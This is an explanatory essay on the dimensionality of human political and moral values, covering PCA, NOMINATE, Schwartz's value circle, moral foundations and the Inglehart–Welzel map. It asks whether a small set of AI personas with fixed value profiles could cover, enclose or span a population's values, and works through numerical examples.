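# How many dimensions human values have, and whether a few AI personas can span them

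## What does it mean for values to have dimensions, and for a few models to span them?

People's values are correlated. For example, someone who wants higher taxes on large incomes probably also wants a higher minimum wage. Social scientists summarise such patterns with *dimensions*, which are axes along which people differ. The left–right axis in politics is the most familiar one. Researchers infer dimensions from correlations among people's answers or choices, since they can't observe them directly.

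The idea is relevant to how developers might build AI for people who disagree about values. When a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, gives advice on a personal or moral matter, the advice favours some values over others. Developers mostly train one default set of values for all users. If they instead offered a handful of models with different values, how many people would find their own values in one of the models, or somewhere between them?

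In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues at the company Kera Health Platforms gave 1,649 US adults and 23 existing models the same ten dilemmas. Each dilemma was a choice between two of five values: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Helpfulness or autonomy was the top value for 37% of the people, but for none of the models. The researchers chose the values and wrote the dilemmas themselves, so the percentage might differ in another test. Still, the result shows that even 23 models can fail to match the top values of a large group of people.

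### From correlated answers to dimensions

Five invented people rate four policies from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for):

| | Tax high incomes more | Raise the minimum wage | Admit more immigrants | Legalise cannabis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Boris | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Chen | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Dina | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Emil | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The average on every question is 5, and people who score higher on one question tend to score higher on the others. Correlations between pairs of questions run from 0.73 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, so each person's four numbers repeat much of the same information. We can give each person a single number for general sympathy with these policies: 3 for Amara, 1.5 for Boris, 0 for Chen, −1.5 for Dina and −3 for Emil. Adding that number to the average of 5 reproduces 87% of the differences in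 the table, measured in squared distances from the average. This share is called the *variance explained*.

A single number describes Boris poorly, because it puts him at 6.5 on every question when he gives the tax a 5 and cannabis an 8. A second dimension, which contrasts the two economic questions with the two social ones, captures most of this gap. Together the two dimensions reproduce 96% of the differences. The remaining 4% is the *residual*, the part of people's preferences that the chosen dimensions do not reproduce.

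One equation describes the whole exercise:

**answer = average + (person's position × question's loading) + residual**

A question's *loading* on a dimension is how strongly that dimension moves the answers to it. With two dimensions, we add two products, each a person's position on a dimension times the question's loading on it. In the table, every question has a loading of 1 on the first dimension. On the second, the economic questions have a loading of 1 and the social questions have a loading of −1. Boris's positions are 1.5 and −1, so his answer on taxes breaks down as 5 = 5 + (1.5 × 1) + (−1 × 1) − 0.5.

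Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which people's answers vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variance, and so on. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, describe the results as new uncorrelated variables that successively maximise variance. PCA can continue until no variance remains, so the analyst has to decide where to stop and treats any variance left over as residual.

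Factor analysis assumes that a few hidden factors produce the correlations between answers, and that answers to each question also vary for reasons specific to that question, such as a quirk of wording or a concern that nothing else in the survey touches. It therefore accounts only for the variance that questions share, while PCA describes all of the variance. Percentages of variance from the two methods are not directly comparable.

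In *Recovering a Basic Space From a Set of Issue Scales* (1998), the political scientist Keith Poole used the same kind of equation for surveys in which people place themselves on seven-point scales. Voteview, a political science site, describes the equation as positions on "basic" dimensions times weights, plus a constant, plus error. The method allows for missing answers, since not everyone takes a position on every issue.

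*Low-Dimensional Ideology is a Special Case of the Manifold Hypothesis*, an essay on political methodology, relays a classic answer to why opinions correlate. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse wrote of "constraints" on belief, which can be logical, psychological (a committed Marxist takes on the beliefs that go with Marxism), or social (a shared sense, varying by time and place, of which beliefs go together). The essay also suggests that many voters have a left–right position but no real view on, say, redistribution apart from it. A model with the same position would match nearly everything such voters think about politics. The essay warns that PCA preserves the variance of the questions, not the distances between people, so it can force unusual but coherent voters, such as libertarians, onto an axis that fits them badly.

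### Value profiles, utility functions and personas

A *value profile* is the full pattern of preferences that a person or a model acts on. Researchers approximate it with something they can measure. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) used a questionnaire in which 959 US adults rated how much they resembled the people in 57 short descriptions. They averaged each person's ratings for each of 19 values, then subtracted that person's overall average from each result. This gave each respondent 19 scores, with positive scores for the values that mattered more to them than their average.

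A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. A profile becomes a utility function once there is a way to score outcomes against it. To compute the score, Mitic and colleagues simply multiply the weight a person gives each value by the weight a model gives it, then add the products. If a person puts 0.6 of their weight on honesty and 0.4 on autonomy, and a model puts 0.5 of its weight on honesty and 0.1 on autonomy, the score is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

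A *persona* is a model, or a setting of a model, with its own stable value profile, so one model might supply several. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, argues that a language model learns to simulate a vast range of characters in its initial training. Later training refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with.

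A model has a single position along the dimensions of value only if its profile stays the same when the form of the question changes, and it may not be that stable. *STONIC* (2026), a study of how to measure models' values, compares a model's ratings of proposed responses, its choices between responses, and the answers it writes itself. In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 rated one response highest, chose a different one in a direct comparison, and then wrote its own answer about safety and control.

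### Cover, hull and span

"A few personas are enough" can mean three different things, and a small map makes the differences visible. Let a person's economic position be the gap between their average answer on taxes and wages and the public's average of 5. Let the social position be the same gap for immigration and cannabis. Three personas are available:

- X opposes all four policies, answering 2 each time, and sits at (−3, −3).
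- Y supports the economic policies with an 8 and opposes the social ones with a 2, at (3, −3).
- Z does the reverse, at (−3, 3).

Four new people join them on the map:

| Person | Position (economic, social) | Distance to nearest persona | Weights on X, Y, Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farid | (3, −2) | 1.0 | −1/6, 1, 1/6 |
| Grace | (0, −1) | 3.6 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| Hugo | (0, 0) | 4.2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
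| Ines | (3, 3) | 6.0 | −1, 1, 1 |

A *cover* is a set of personas such that every person is within a stated distance of at least one of them. If that distance is 1, only Farid is covered, by Y. Whether the personas form a cover depends heavily on the distance chosen, since with a large enough distance they would cover everybody.

*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) applies a test of this kind to 1,734 real people. It describes each person by up to five numbers for traits such as fairness, trust and attitude to risk, and uses them to steer an AI model towards that person's behaviour. The model's default prompt matched only 30 people within an error of 0.1. Another 447 needed one dimension, and the rest needed more. The best-fitting descriptions still fell into fewer than a dozen clusters, which is encouraging for attempts to cover a population with a short list of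 descriptions.

Clusters need not have gaps between them, though. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, into five archetypes, but describes the whole population as broad and densely interconnected. When people form a continuum, some will fall near the border between two types.

The *convex hull* is the set of all weighted averages of the personas' profiles, with weights that are not negative and sum to one. For X, Y and Z it is the triangle between them, and Grace is inside it. Y differs from X only in being 6 points higher economically, and Z only in being 6 points higher socially. Grace is 3 points above X economically, so Y's weight is 3/6, or one half. She is 2 points above X socially, so Z's weight is 2/6, or one third. X gets the remaining sixth. The weighted average is 1/2 × 8 + 1/3 × 2 + 1/6 × 2 = 5 on the economic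 questions and 1/2 × 2 + 1/3 × 8 + 1/6 × 2 = 4 on the social ones, which matches Grace's positions.

Archetypal analysis is a statistical method for describing real people this way. It looks for extreme cases and treats everyone else as a mixture of them. *A Survey on Archetypal Analysis* (Alcacer, Epifanio and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to an air-pollution project whose computer model was so slow that researchers could simulate only a few days and needed "prototypical" ones.

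Wedenborg, Harborg and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Human Responses by Ordinal Archetypal Analysis*, applied archetypal analysis to 1,897 British respondents' answers to 21 questions about their values. They settled on four archetypes. One represents people who identify with nearly all the values in the questionnaire, and another represents people who identify with few of them. There were also signs of a conservative type and a rebellious one. The fit improved gradually as they added archetypes, so they had to make a judgement call, and they chose the largest number that still gave stable results.

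The *linear span* is the set of all profiles obtainable by adding the personas' profiles with any weights, including negative ones. Ines is in the span of X, Y and Z but outside their hull. She supports all four policies with an 8, and Y + Z − X matches her profile, with 8 + 2 − 2 on the economic questions and 2 + 8 − 2 on the social ones. She can take advice from Y and from Z, but it is unclear what it would mean to take advice from X with a weight of minus one. Without negative weights, the closest average to her profile is half Y and half Z, which is the average citizen's profile and has a 5 wherever she has an 8. Everyone on this flat map is in the span. Someone could be outside it only if they had a conviction that the two axes don't capture, which is called a residual.

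Alcacer and colleagues compare the corresponding statistical methods, which differ largely in the weights they allow. PCA puts no restriction on the weights. Archetypal analysis requires them to be non-negative and sum to one. The clustering method k-means gives each person a weight of one on a single type and zero on the others. For any fixed set of personas, then, the span fits people at least as well as the hull, and the hull at least as well as the nearest persona. These three measures are easy to confuse. "Five dimensions explain 80% of the variance" is a claim about span, and it can be true even when the hull of the models on the market contains almost nobody.

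The study by Mitic and colleagues comes close to that situation. The hull of the 23 models filled about 2% of the volume of the hull of the human profiles. The gap in width was smaller, because volume shrinks quickly as dimensions are added. Five weights that sum to one leave four free directions, and the models' hull was about 39% as wide as the human one in each. Raising 0.39 to the fourth power gives roughly 2%.

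### The argument in four premises

The case for a small set of personas can now be stated in full:

1. People differ along few dimensions.
2. Those dimensions capture what matters to each person.
3. A few personas can enclose the population.
4. Being enclosed benefits the person.

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post, defends a strong version of premise 1. It argues that evolution shaped human motivation through a small number of channels, and estimates that learning ten-dimensional values would take about 200 times fewer demonstrations than learning thousand-dimensional ones. A commenter objected that something can have few dimensions and still be complex. A model may well have a single internal direction for "elephant", but one number would not explain to an alien what an elephant is. Another commenter agreed with much of this but still guessed that, in a hypothetical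 PCA of all actions rated for goodness, fewer than ten components would explain most of the variance.

The objection matters less for covering a population than it seems to. Whatever everyone shares, however intricate, is part of the average in the equation, and only the differences between people count as dimensions. A persona still has to get the shared part right. Mitic and colleagues found that the first component explained 35% of the variance in their human profiles. Four equally important directions would each explain 25%, so no single axis dominates in that data.

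Premise 2 can fail while premise 1 holds. In the table of five people, the first dimension explains 87% of the differences overall, but only 64% of Boris's differences from the average, compared with 95% of Amara's. The statistic also gives every question equal weight. If Boris cares more about taxes than about the other three policies together, a persona that matches him only on those three represents him poorly.

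Premise 3 depends on the personas' positions as well as their number, although the minimum number needed rises with the number of dimensions. A fourth persona next to Y would hardly change the triangle, while one at (3, 3) would turn it into a square with Ines at the corner.

Hugo tests premise 4. He is inside the hull, exactly halfway between Y and Z, and would answer 5 to everything. A single model built as an even blend of Y and Z would suit him perfectly. If he has to use Y or Z as they are, every answer is 3 points off, so being in the hull does not help him. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that a user in a comparable position can do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned model, under a hull condition on utility functions called market alignment. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the analysis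 to many users. But the gain in their model comes from AI providers who adjust how their systems behave as they compete to influence the user's decisions. Personas with fixed behaviour do not adjust, so any benefit to Hugo would have to come from another source.

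## How many dimensions do political opinions have?

The best-known measurements of political dimensions come from legislatures, where members vote hundreds of times on the record. In the 1980s, Keith Poole, whose survey method appears in the previous section, and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal developed NOMINATE, which turns those records into a map of the members. One dimension accounted for most votes in the US Congress. Researchers still disagree about whether legislators' opinions are that simple and whether ordinary people's opinions have the same structure.

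### How NOMINATE maps a legislature

Poole's book *Spatial Models of Parliamentary Voting* sets out the model behind the map. Each legislator has an *ideal point*, the position they like best, and they like other positions less the further away they are. Each recorded vote, or *roll call*, has two points, one for the policy that follows if the motion passes and one for the policy that follows if it fails. Legislators usually vote for the outcome closer to their ideal point.

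Suppose the map has a single dimension, running from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and a bill would move policy from −0.6 to 0.4. The midpoint between those positions is −0.1. A legislator at 0.5 is closer to the bill and will probably vote for it, while one at −0.8 will probably vote against it. A legislator at −0.2 is just on the "no" side of the midpoint and could vote either way.

Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, use a close relative of NOMINATE that turns these distances into probabilities:

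**probability of voting yes = Φ(α + β × ideal point)**

The function Φ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The value of α determines the probability that a legislator at the centre of the map votes yes, and β is the vote's loading on the left–right dimension. Both depend on where the two outcomes are and on how random legislators' choices are. If the random part has a standard deviation of 1, α is 0.2 and β is 2 for this bill. The legislators at 0.5, −0.2 and −0.8 then vote yes with probabilities of 88%, 42% and 8%.

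Nobody knows these points in advance, so the computer starts with a rough guess at the members' positions. It then finds the outcome points that best fit the votes, uses them to improve the members' positions, and repeats both steps until the map stops changing.

A map with one dimension correctly classified about 80% of individual votes in the House and Senate, according to Heidenreich's notes on Poole and Rosenthal's 1985 paper. Voteview's *Optimal Classification Scores* covers a much longer record, using a related method of Poole's that searches for the positions that produce the fewest errors. With two dimensions, that method correctly classified 88% of 15.7 million votes in about 88,000 roll calls.

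These percentages need a baseline, because many votes are lopsided. In Voteview's data, guessing that every member voted with the winning side would be right about 66.5% of the time. It would produce roughly 5.25 million errors, compared with 1.88 million for the map. The map thus removes 64% of the errors, a measure political scientists call the *aggregate proportional reduction in error*.

The second dimension used to matter more than it does now. *Polarization and Ideology* (Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks, 2014) includes a chart of the US Senate from 1945 to 2010, in which the first dimension fits better over time and the second adds less, until it adds nothing in recent years. Civil rights and abortion once divided members differently from other issues, but both now follow the main left–right line.

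### Can parties make many dimensions look like one?

This trend is usually taken to mean that ideology has become more central to how members vote. Aldrich and colleagues argue that the same trend could appear simply because the parties have moved apart, even if members' opinions fit together the same way as before.

A hypothetical legislature shows how this could happen. It has two parties of equal size and 15 issues. On every issue, one party's average position is −2 and the other's is 2, and members vary around their party's average with a standard deviation of 1. Within a party, a member's position on one issue doesn't help predict their position on another, so members of the same party differ along 15 separate dimensions. But across the whole legislature, any two issues correlate at 0.8, because a member's position on one issue nearly always indicates their party. PCA's first dimension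 would explain 81% of the variance.

Aldrich and colleagues ran simulations of this kind with roll-call votes, varying the true number of dimensions and the distance between the parties. Once the parties were far enough apart on even a few dimensions, the standard procedure gave an estimate of one or two dimensions, whether the true number was one or fifteen. Analysing each party separately gave a better estimate. When they did this for the real Senate, they found relatively weak evidence for a small number of dimensions.

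Grouping votes together can also hide complexity. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* examines votes from 1955 to 2008 by bill and by policy area. Voting patterns within individual bills were usually complex, and the liberal–conservative dimension looked more dominant as the researchers combined more votes.

Party leaders also influence which votes take place. If they block votes on issues that divide their own members, the record will have few votes that could show those divisions. Other votes may have little to do with ideology, but NOMINATE treats them like any others. *Polarization is an output of our process*, a LegBranch essay on Congress, gives as examples fights over patronage and votes that a party frames for tactical advantage.

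Party discipline is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Marble and Tyler analysed a survey in which 225 US state legislators anonymously answered 31 policy questions. One dimension still predicted about 83% of their answers, over 20 percentage points more than a model that ignored ideal points. This doesn't rule out the statistical problem, since two groups with very different opinions would produce one large dimension even in an anonymous survey. A model that matched a legislator's party would therefore agree with most of their votes, but might predict poorly on issues that divide the party.

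### Do ordinary people's opinions hang together?

In 1964, Philip Converse argued that most Americans' political opinions were only weakly connected. He used the term *constraint* for how well one of a person's attitudes predicts the others. He compared candidates in the 1958 congressional elections with ordinary voters and found that the candidates' opinions were much more closely linked. He concluded that most voters did not know enough about politics to have a coherent ideology. *One-dimensional, multidimensional, or non-dimensional?* (Mongrain and Walgrave, 2026) reviews the six decades of debate that followed.

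Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder replied in *The Strength of Issues* (2008) that much of this incoherence came from measurement error. A single survey question is noisy because people misread it, answer in a hurry, or react to a particular word. Averaging many questions on the same broad area, such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy, reduces this error.

Averaging a person's answers to several questions reduces the noise in them. Suppose that 30% of the variance in each answer comes from a stable position and 70% from noise that differs from question to question. Two single answers then correlate at only 0.3. If we average ten answers, the noise variance falls to a tenth, or 7%, while the stable part remains at 30%. Two such averages correlate at 30/37, or 0.81. People who look erratic on single questions can thus have quite steady positions in a broad area.

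Averaging can remove real opinions along with noise. Marble and Tyler give the example of a fiscal conservative who favours generous unemployment benefits, perhaps after a spell without work. Averaging treats that opinion as a departure from the person's general position, just as it treats an answer to a misread question. But if the person wants advice on unemployment benefits, that opinion is the one that matters.

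Later researchers disagree. Freeze and Montgomery (2015), in *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, argue that the instability and incoherence of the public's opinions are both overstated. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) revisited the averaging argument and were less optimistic, finding, according to Mongrain and Walgrave, that roughly 20% to 40% of Americans hold meaningful and stable views on prominent policy issues.

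### Few dimensions and weak ones

Marble and Tyler distinguish the number of dimensions from constraint. The number of dimensions is how many underlying positions a population uses to organise its opinions, and constraint is how much those positions affect any particular opinion. Many researchers have treated weak links between opinions as a sign of many dimensions, but a population could have a single dimension that explains very little, or five that explain nearly everything.

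To measure both, they hid a tenth of the individual answers in each dataset, fitted their model to the rest and used it to predict the hidden ones. Their baseline model used the popularity of each answer but no information about the person.

| Group | Data | Correct with one dimension | Gain over baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US senators | 645 roll calls, 2005–2007 | nearly 90% | about 20 |
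| US state legislators | 31 survey questions | about 83% | over 20 |
| US public, strongly ideological by their own description | 28 survey questions, 2012 | 73% | 13 |
| US public | the same 28 questions | 69% | 7 |
| US public | 10 questions on bills before Congress, 2012 | 71% | 8 |

Adding a second dimension did not improve predictions for the public, and further dimensions made them worse. With more dimensions, the model fit coincidences in the visible answers that did not carry over to the hidden ones. The method can detect many dimensions when they exist, since similar models of film ratings on Netflix keep improving until they have 30 or 60.

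Senators' questions may just have divided left from right better than the public's. To check this, Marble and Tyler compared senators and the public on the same bills. One dimension raised accuracy from under 60% to nearly 90% for senators, and from 63% to 71% for the public. Accuracy reached 79% among members of the public who were demographically similar to senators, so demographics explain some of the gap, but most of it remains.

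### The case for two dimensions

Other researchers think that a single dimension misdescribes a large part of the public. In 2009, Shawn Treier and Sunshine Hillygus argued that many Americans who call themselves moderate, or who answer "don't know" when asked to place themselves between left and right, have clear opinions, some left-wing and some right-wing. Someone might oppose state intervention in the economy but support abortion rights. Mongrain and Walgrave explain that such people can be consistent on economic issues and consistent on social ones, yet a single scale puts them in the middle. Stanley Feldman and Christopher Johnston reached a similar conclusion in 2014. Some of the people they studied were on the left or the right on both economic and social issues, while others combined conservative views on one with liberal or moderate views on the other.

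This is compatible with the prediction results if economic and social positions are correlated. If the correlation is 0.6, for example, a single left–right axis captures 80% of the variance in the two positions, and the difference between them captures the other 20%. With a few dozen noisy answers per person, a model may be unable to estimate that difference well enough to improve its predictions. But the main axis puts someone who is economically left-wing and socially conservative near the centre, so the difference is still essential for describing that person's views.

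The choice of method can affect how visible these people are. *Low-Dimensional Ideology is a Special Case of the Manifold Hypothesis* describes a 2024 test in which Christopher Hare, Benjamin Highton and Bradford Jones used multidimensional scaling. This method places people on a map so that the distances between them match the differences in their answers as closely as possible. Two people who disagree on many questions should be far apart on the map, even if both have moderate left–right scores. This makes it a harder test of low dimensionality than PCA.

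Researchers also disagree about how much a second dimension adds. Marble and Tyler cite a study by Benjamin Lauderdale, Chris Hanretty and Nick Vivyan in which a second dimension nearly doubled the share of variance in people's stated preferences that ideology could explain. Explaining variance in this way is a different test from predicting hidden answers, so a second dimension can look useful on only one of them.

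### Economic and cultural views around the world

In American politics, conservative views on the economy usually go with conservative views on culture. Mongrain and Walgrave describe a 2019 study by Ariel Malka, Yphtach Lelkes and Christopher Soto as the most ambitious attempt to test whether the same is true elsewhere. The study used World Values Survey answers from about 326,000 people in 99 countries between 1989 and 2014. The cultural questions were about sexual morality, immigration and women's role in the workforce, and the economic questions were about social welfare and private or government ownership of business.

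The average correlation within countries was slightly negative for all six pairs of cultural and economic attitudes. Depending on the pair, right-wing cultural views clearly went with right-wing economic views in 7% to 21% of countries, and with left-wing economic views in 34% to 58%. Negative correlations were especially common in formerly communist countries. The main exception was politically engaged people in more developed countries, whose cultural and economic views were slightly positively correlated or uncorrelated.

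One possible explanation is that some people want both cultural and economic protection. People who had a stronger need for security and certainty, less education, or lower incomes tended to favour both traditional culture and a larger economic role for government. Parties that bundle free markets with traditional values, or redistribution with progressive ones, offer these people only half of what they want.

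Each attitude in this study rested on only one or two questions, so random error probably made the correlations look weaker than they are. But it could not have turned generally positive correlations into negative ones, so the result is a serious problem for any single left–right scale. The result also matters for choosing personas. On the map in the previous section, persona Y supports the economic policies and opposes the social ones. Y would not be near either a conventional left-wing model or a conventional right-wing model, or on the line between them.

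In Western Europe, the opinions of legislators and voters can differ in their number of dimensions as well as in constraint. Mongrain and Walgrave cite a study from the 1970s in which Dutch members of parliament divided along one progressive–conservative axis and the Dutch public along two, one economic and one about personal freedom and tradition. They also cite a 2025 study by Anna-Sophie Kurella and Milena Rapp, which used questions about general attitudes instead of specific policies. Most West European party systems have an economic axis and a cultural one, but the study found three to five dimensions in public opinion, depending on the country. Opinions on newer cultural issues often had little connection with older divisions over morality.

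### Six million Belgian questionnaires

The largest recent dataset comes from Belgium, a country of about 12 million people. Before the elections of June 2024, Belgians completed more than six million sessions of the Vote Test, an online questionnaire that compares users' opinions with those of the parties. It had 12 versions, each with 25 to 35 statements such as "Belgium must leave NATO". Its developers chose statements that divided the parties, and all 13 party leaders also responded to them. Mongrain and Walgrave used the answers to look for ideological structure.

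They found little correlation between opinions. In the most popular Dutch-language version, the average absolute correlation between two statements was 0.15, and only 4% of pairs reached 0.4. Opinions about immigration were the most closely connected in nine of the 12 versions.

The researchers settled on four factors for the two general versions, in Dutch and in French, which together explained about 32% of the variance. The largest factor in the Dutch version was mainly about immigration and explained 14%. Two of the four had no clear theme. A model with only an economic and a cultural dimension fitted the answers poorly, even after the researchers removed statements with no obvious connection to left or right.

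Users of such questionnaires tend to know more about politics than the average citizen, which should make their opinions look more organised, so who took part probably doesn't explain the weak structure. The topics may have contributed, since the statements were about specific policies. Rovny and Marks (2016) point out in *Issues and Dimensions* that the structure researchers find in public opinion depends on which topics they ask about and how general the questions are.

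Mongrain and Walgrave contrast the public with the party leaders, whose average correlation was 0.34 on the Dutch version and 0.42 on the French one. But only seven leaders answered the Dutch version and six the French. Groups this small produce large correlations by chance, and seven people answering at random would also average about 0.34. The leaders' answers do have real structure, because issues that correlated for them tended to correlate for citizens too. Still, the American comparisons are better evidence that politicians' opinions are more tightly organised than the public's, because they cover over a hundred senators and 225 state legislators.

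Users of most versions could also mark statements as especially important. The correlations rose substantially when the researchers looked only at pairs of statements that a person had marked. People marked few statements, so giving these more weight in the full models made no visible difference. People's opinions may therefore be better organised on the issues they care about most, where a good match with an AI model would also matter most.

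### Are opinions becoming more aligned?

Mongrain and Walgrave report that Hare, in a 2022 study, found that Americans' opinions were consolidating into a single left–right dimension between 1980 and 2016. Hare attributed this to *conflict extension*, in which parties take opposing sides on more and more issues, so that people who follow politics even moderately can learn which positions go together. The political scientist Nathan Kalmoe has questioned evidence of this kind because surveys have become less representative. If the people who still answer them are more ideological than those who don't, opinions will seem more aligned even if nobody's have changed.

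Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives little sign of a single dimension emerging in Europe. Mongrain and Walgrave see their results as contradicting the idea that Belgian voters have sorted themselves by ideology. Their data come from one election year, which is enough to show that alignment is weak but not whether it has grown. They repeated the analysis with a similar questionnaire from Ireland's 2024 election and found much the same pattern. Both countries have proportional voting and coalition governments, which may give parties less reason to split along the same line on every issue.

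### What number is defensible?

One dimension is now enough to predict most votes by US legislators, and a second was useful for much of the twentieth century. Legislators could have many more separate disagreements than this, and votes that divide the parties are a poor way to count them.

One dimension describes the opinions of politically attentive citizens reasonably well in the United States, where the parties have tied economic and cultural issues together. Two dimensions are safer elsewhere, since even in developed countries the most engaged citizens show only a slight tendency to combine economic and cultural views along left–right lines.

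The wider public's political opinions plausibly have roughly one to five dimensions. A single dimension gives the best predictions in the American surveys, a two-dimensional model separates economic from cultural views, and several European studies find three to five dimensions. Whichever number is right, the dimensions only weakly predict a person's views on particular issues. A persona could share a Belgian voter's position on all four factors and still disagree with that voter about NATO, the retirement age or abortion.

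## How many dimensions do moral and personal values have?

Political questions cover only part of what people care about. Someone who asks an AI model for advice about a career, a marriage or a sick parent may need it to weigh ambition against loyalty, or tradition against freedom. Psychologists and political scientists have measured these priorities for decades, mostly with questionnaires. Their systems have from two to 19 dimensions, partly because some researchers count broad axes and others count narrow values.

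### Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as goals that guide a person's life across many situations. His 1992 theory has ten, such as security, achievement and benevolence, which means care for the people close to you. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, where each value blends into the next. Neighbouring values, such as pleasure and excitement, are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides, such as excitement and security, usually conflict.

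Researchers can divide the circle into as few or as many values as they like. The broadest common division has four parts: openness to change, self-enhancement (power and achievement), conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and self-transcendence (the welfare of other people and of nature). In *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues split the original ten values into 19 narrower ones. They divided benevolence, for example, into caring for one's group and being dependable.

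*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) tested the 19 values on 53,472 people, using 32 language versions of the questionnaire. As in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study, respondents compared themselves with short descriptions of people, three for each value.

The researchers used multidimensional scaling to map the values in two dimensions, placing strongly correlated values close together. With all groups weighted equally, the 19 values fell in exactly the predicted order around the circle. The horizontal axis, which separates values focused on oneself from values focused on others, matched the prediction in all 49 groups. The vertical axis, which separates growth from self-protection, matched in 40 groups and clearly failed in Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines.

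This is strong evidence about how values relate to one another, but it doesn't show that two numbers are enough to describe a person's values. Two people can score equally high on self-transcendence even if one cares mostly about nature and the other about tolerance. Statistical tests distinguished almost all of the 19 values in every group, so such differences are more than noise. The European Social Survey uses a shorter, 21-question version. In its data from 2002 to 2008, the growth–protection axis accounted for 22% of the variance in answers in one Austrian sample, but less than 5% in samples from Romania, Turkey and Ukraine.

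Narrow values are also harder to measure. The four broad values met the usual standard of reliability in every group, whereas humility, one of the 19, met a looser standard in only four groups. The distinction between achievement and power was clearer in more developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people who live with scarcity may care less about fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest. However, in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) recovered all 19 values and the four broad ones from the answers of a non-Western sample of 9,590 people.

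People also agree on much of the ranking. In the median cultural group, caring for one's group scored 0.79 points above people's average rating and power over others scored 1.40 points below it, a gap of about 2.2 points. For 17 of the 19 values, the middle half of the groups differed by less than half a point. The exceptions were tradition and power over resources, at about 0.6 points each. These comparisons are rough because groups may use the rating scale differently, but a large part of any good persona's value profile would be the same everywhere.

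### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the World Values Survey to place countries on a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional values, which centre on religion, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and participation. Researchers have since used AI models' answers to place them on the same map.

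The two axes describe differences between countries well. *Exploring the Unknown*, an article that predicted countries' positions ahead of the 2005–2006 surveys, reports that two dimensions accounted for over half of the variance between countries in more than twenty variables. These ranged from politics to economic life and sexual behaviour. For ten selected indicators, the two dimensions accounted for more than 70% of the variance.

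Both figures describe country averages. Averaging the answers of a thousand people removes nearly everything on which they differ from one another, and an axis can then explain much more of what is left. For a set of five questions that all correlate equally, the share that one axis explains is:

**share explained = (1 + 4 × correlation) / 5**

Suppose that each axis of the map combines five such questions and that country averages on them correlate at 0.625. The axis then explains 70% of the differences between countries. Suppose also that 20% of the variance in individuals' answers lies between countries, and that answers correlate at 0.15 among people in the same country, about as weakly as in the Belgian questionnaires. Across all individuals, the correlation is 0.2 × 0.625 + 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.245, so the same axis explains 40% of the variance. Within a single country, it explains 32%,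 compared with 20% if the five questions were unrelated.

The lower figure is the relevant one for personas because a persona has to suit an individual. A model at Sweden's position on the map would match the average Swede but could still disagree with most Swedes on many issues.

A dimension that separates countries may not exist among individuals. If religious countries also tend to be poor, religion and worry about money will be correlated across countries, even if religious people are no poorer than their neighbours. Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues note in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?* that the psychologist Geert Hofstede found four dimensions of values among countries but no matching ones among individuals.

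The World and European Values Surveys can also yield more than two dimensions. *Measuring the Dynamics of Cultural Values and their Role in Human Development* (Ruck, 2019) found nine underlying factors in their data from 109 countries.

### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, concerns what people consider right and wrong. It originally had five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The first questionnaire for measuring them had 30 questions. Researchers have used it in hundreds of studies but disagree about whether it measures five separate things.

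*The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* tests a short version of the questionnaire in 30 societies and supports the original five foundations. Zakharin and Bates reached a different conclusion from five studies with 11,496 participants. No existing model fitted the answers adequately. Care and fairness each remained a single factor, but the other three foundations split into five, making seven in total. Purity and sanctity, for example, became separate factors.

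In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They replaced fairness with two foundations: equality, the belief that people should end up with similar amounts, and proportionality, the belief that people should get what they have earned. In their main study, 3,902 people in 19 countries rated 50 statements, such as "I believe chastity is an important virtue". The researchers kept 36 statements, six for each foundation.

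The six-factor structure held across all 19 countries. Equality and proportionality correlated at only 0.21 on average, from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates, so someone's view on one only weakly predicts their view on the other. The six foundations seem to explain about 35% of the variance in answers to single statements, based on the average of each statement's squared loading on its own foundation. This figure is rough because it ignores the overlap between foundations.

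Atari and colleagues also tested whether the six foundations group into fewer clusters. In the United States, Ireland and New Zealand, they formed two, one with care and equality and the other with the remaining four foundations, much like the political left and right. In Peru, equality grouped with purity, and in the remaining 16 countries all six foundations formed a single cluster. A pair of personas designed around the American divide might therefore make little sense in Nigeria or Japan.

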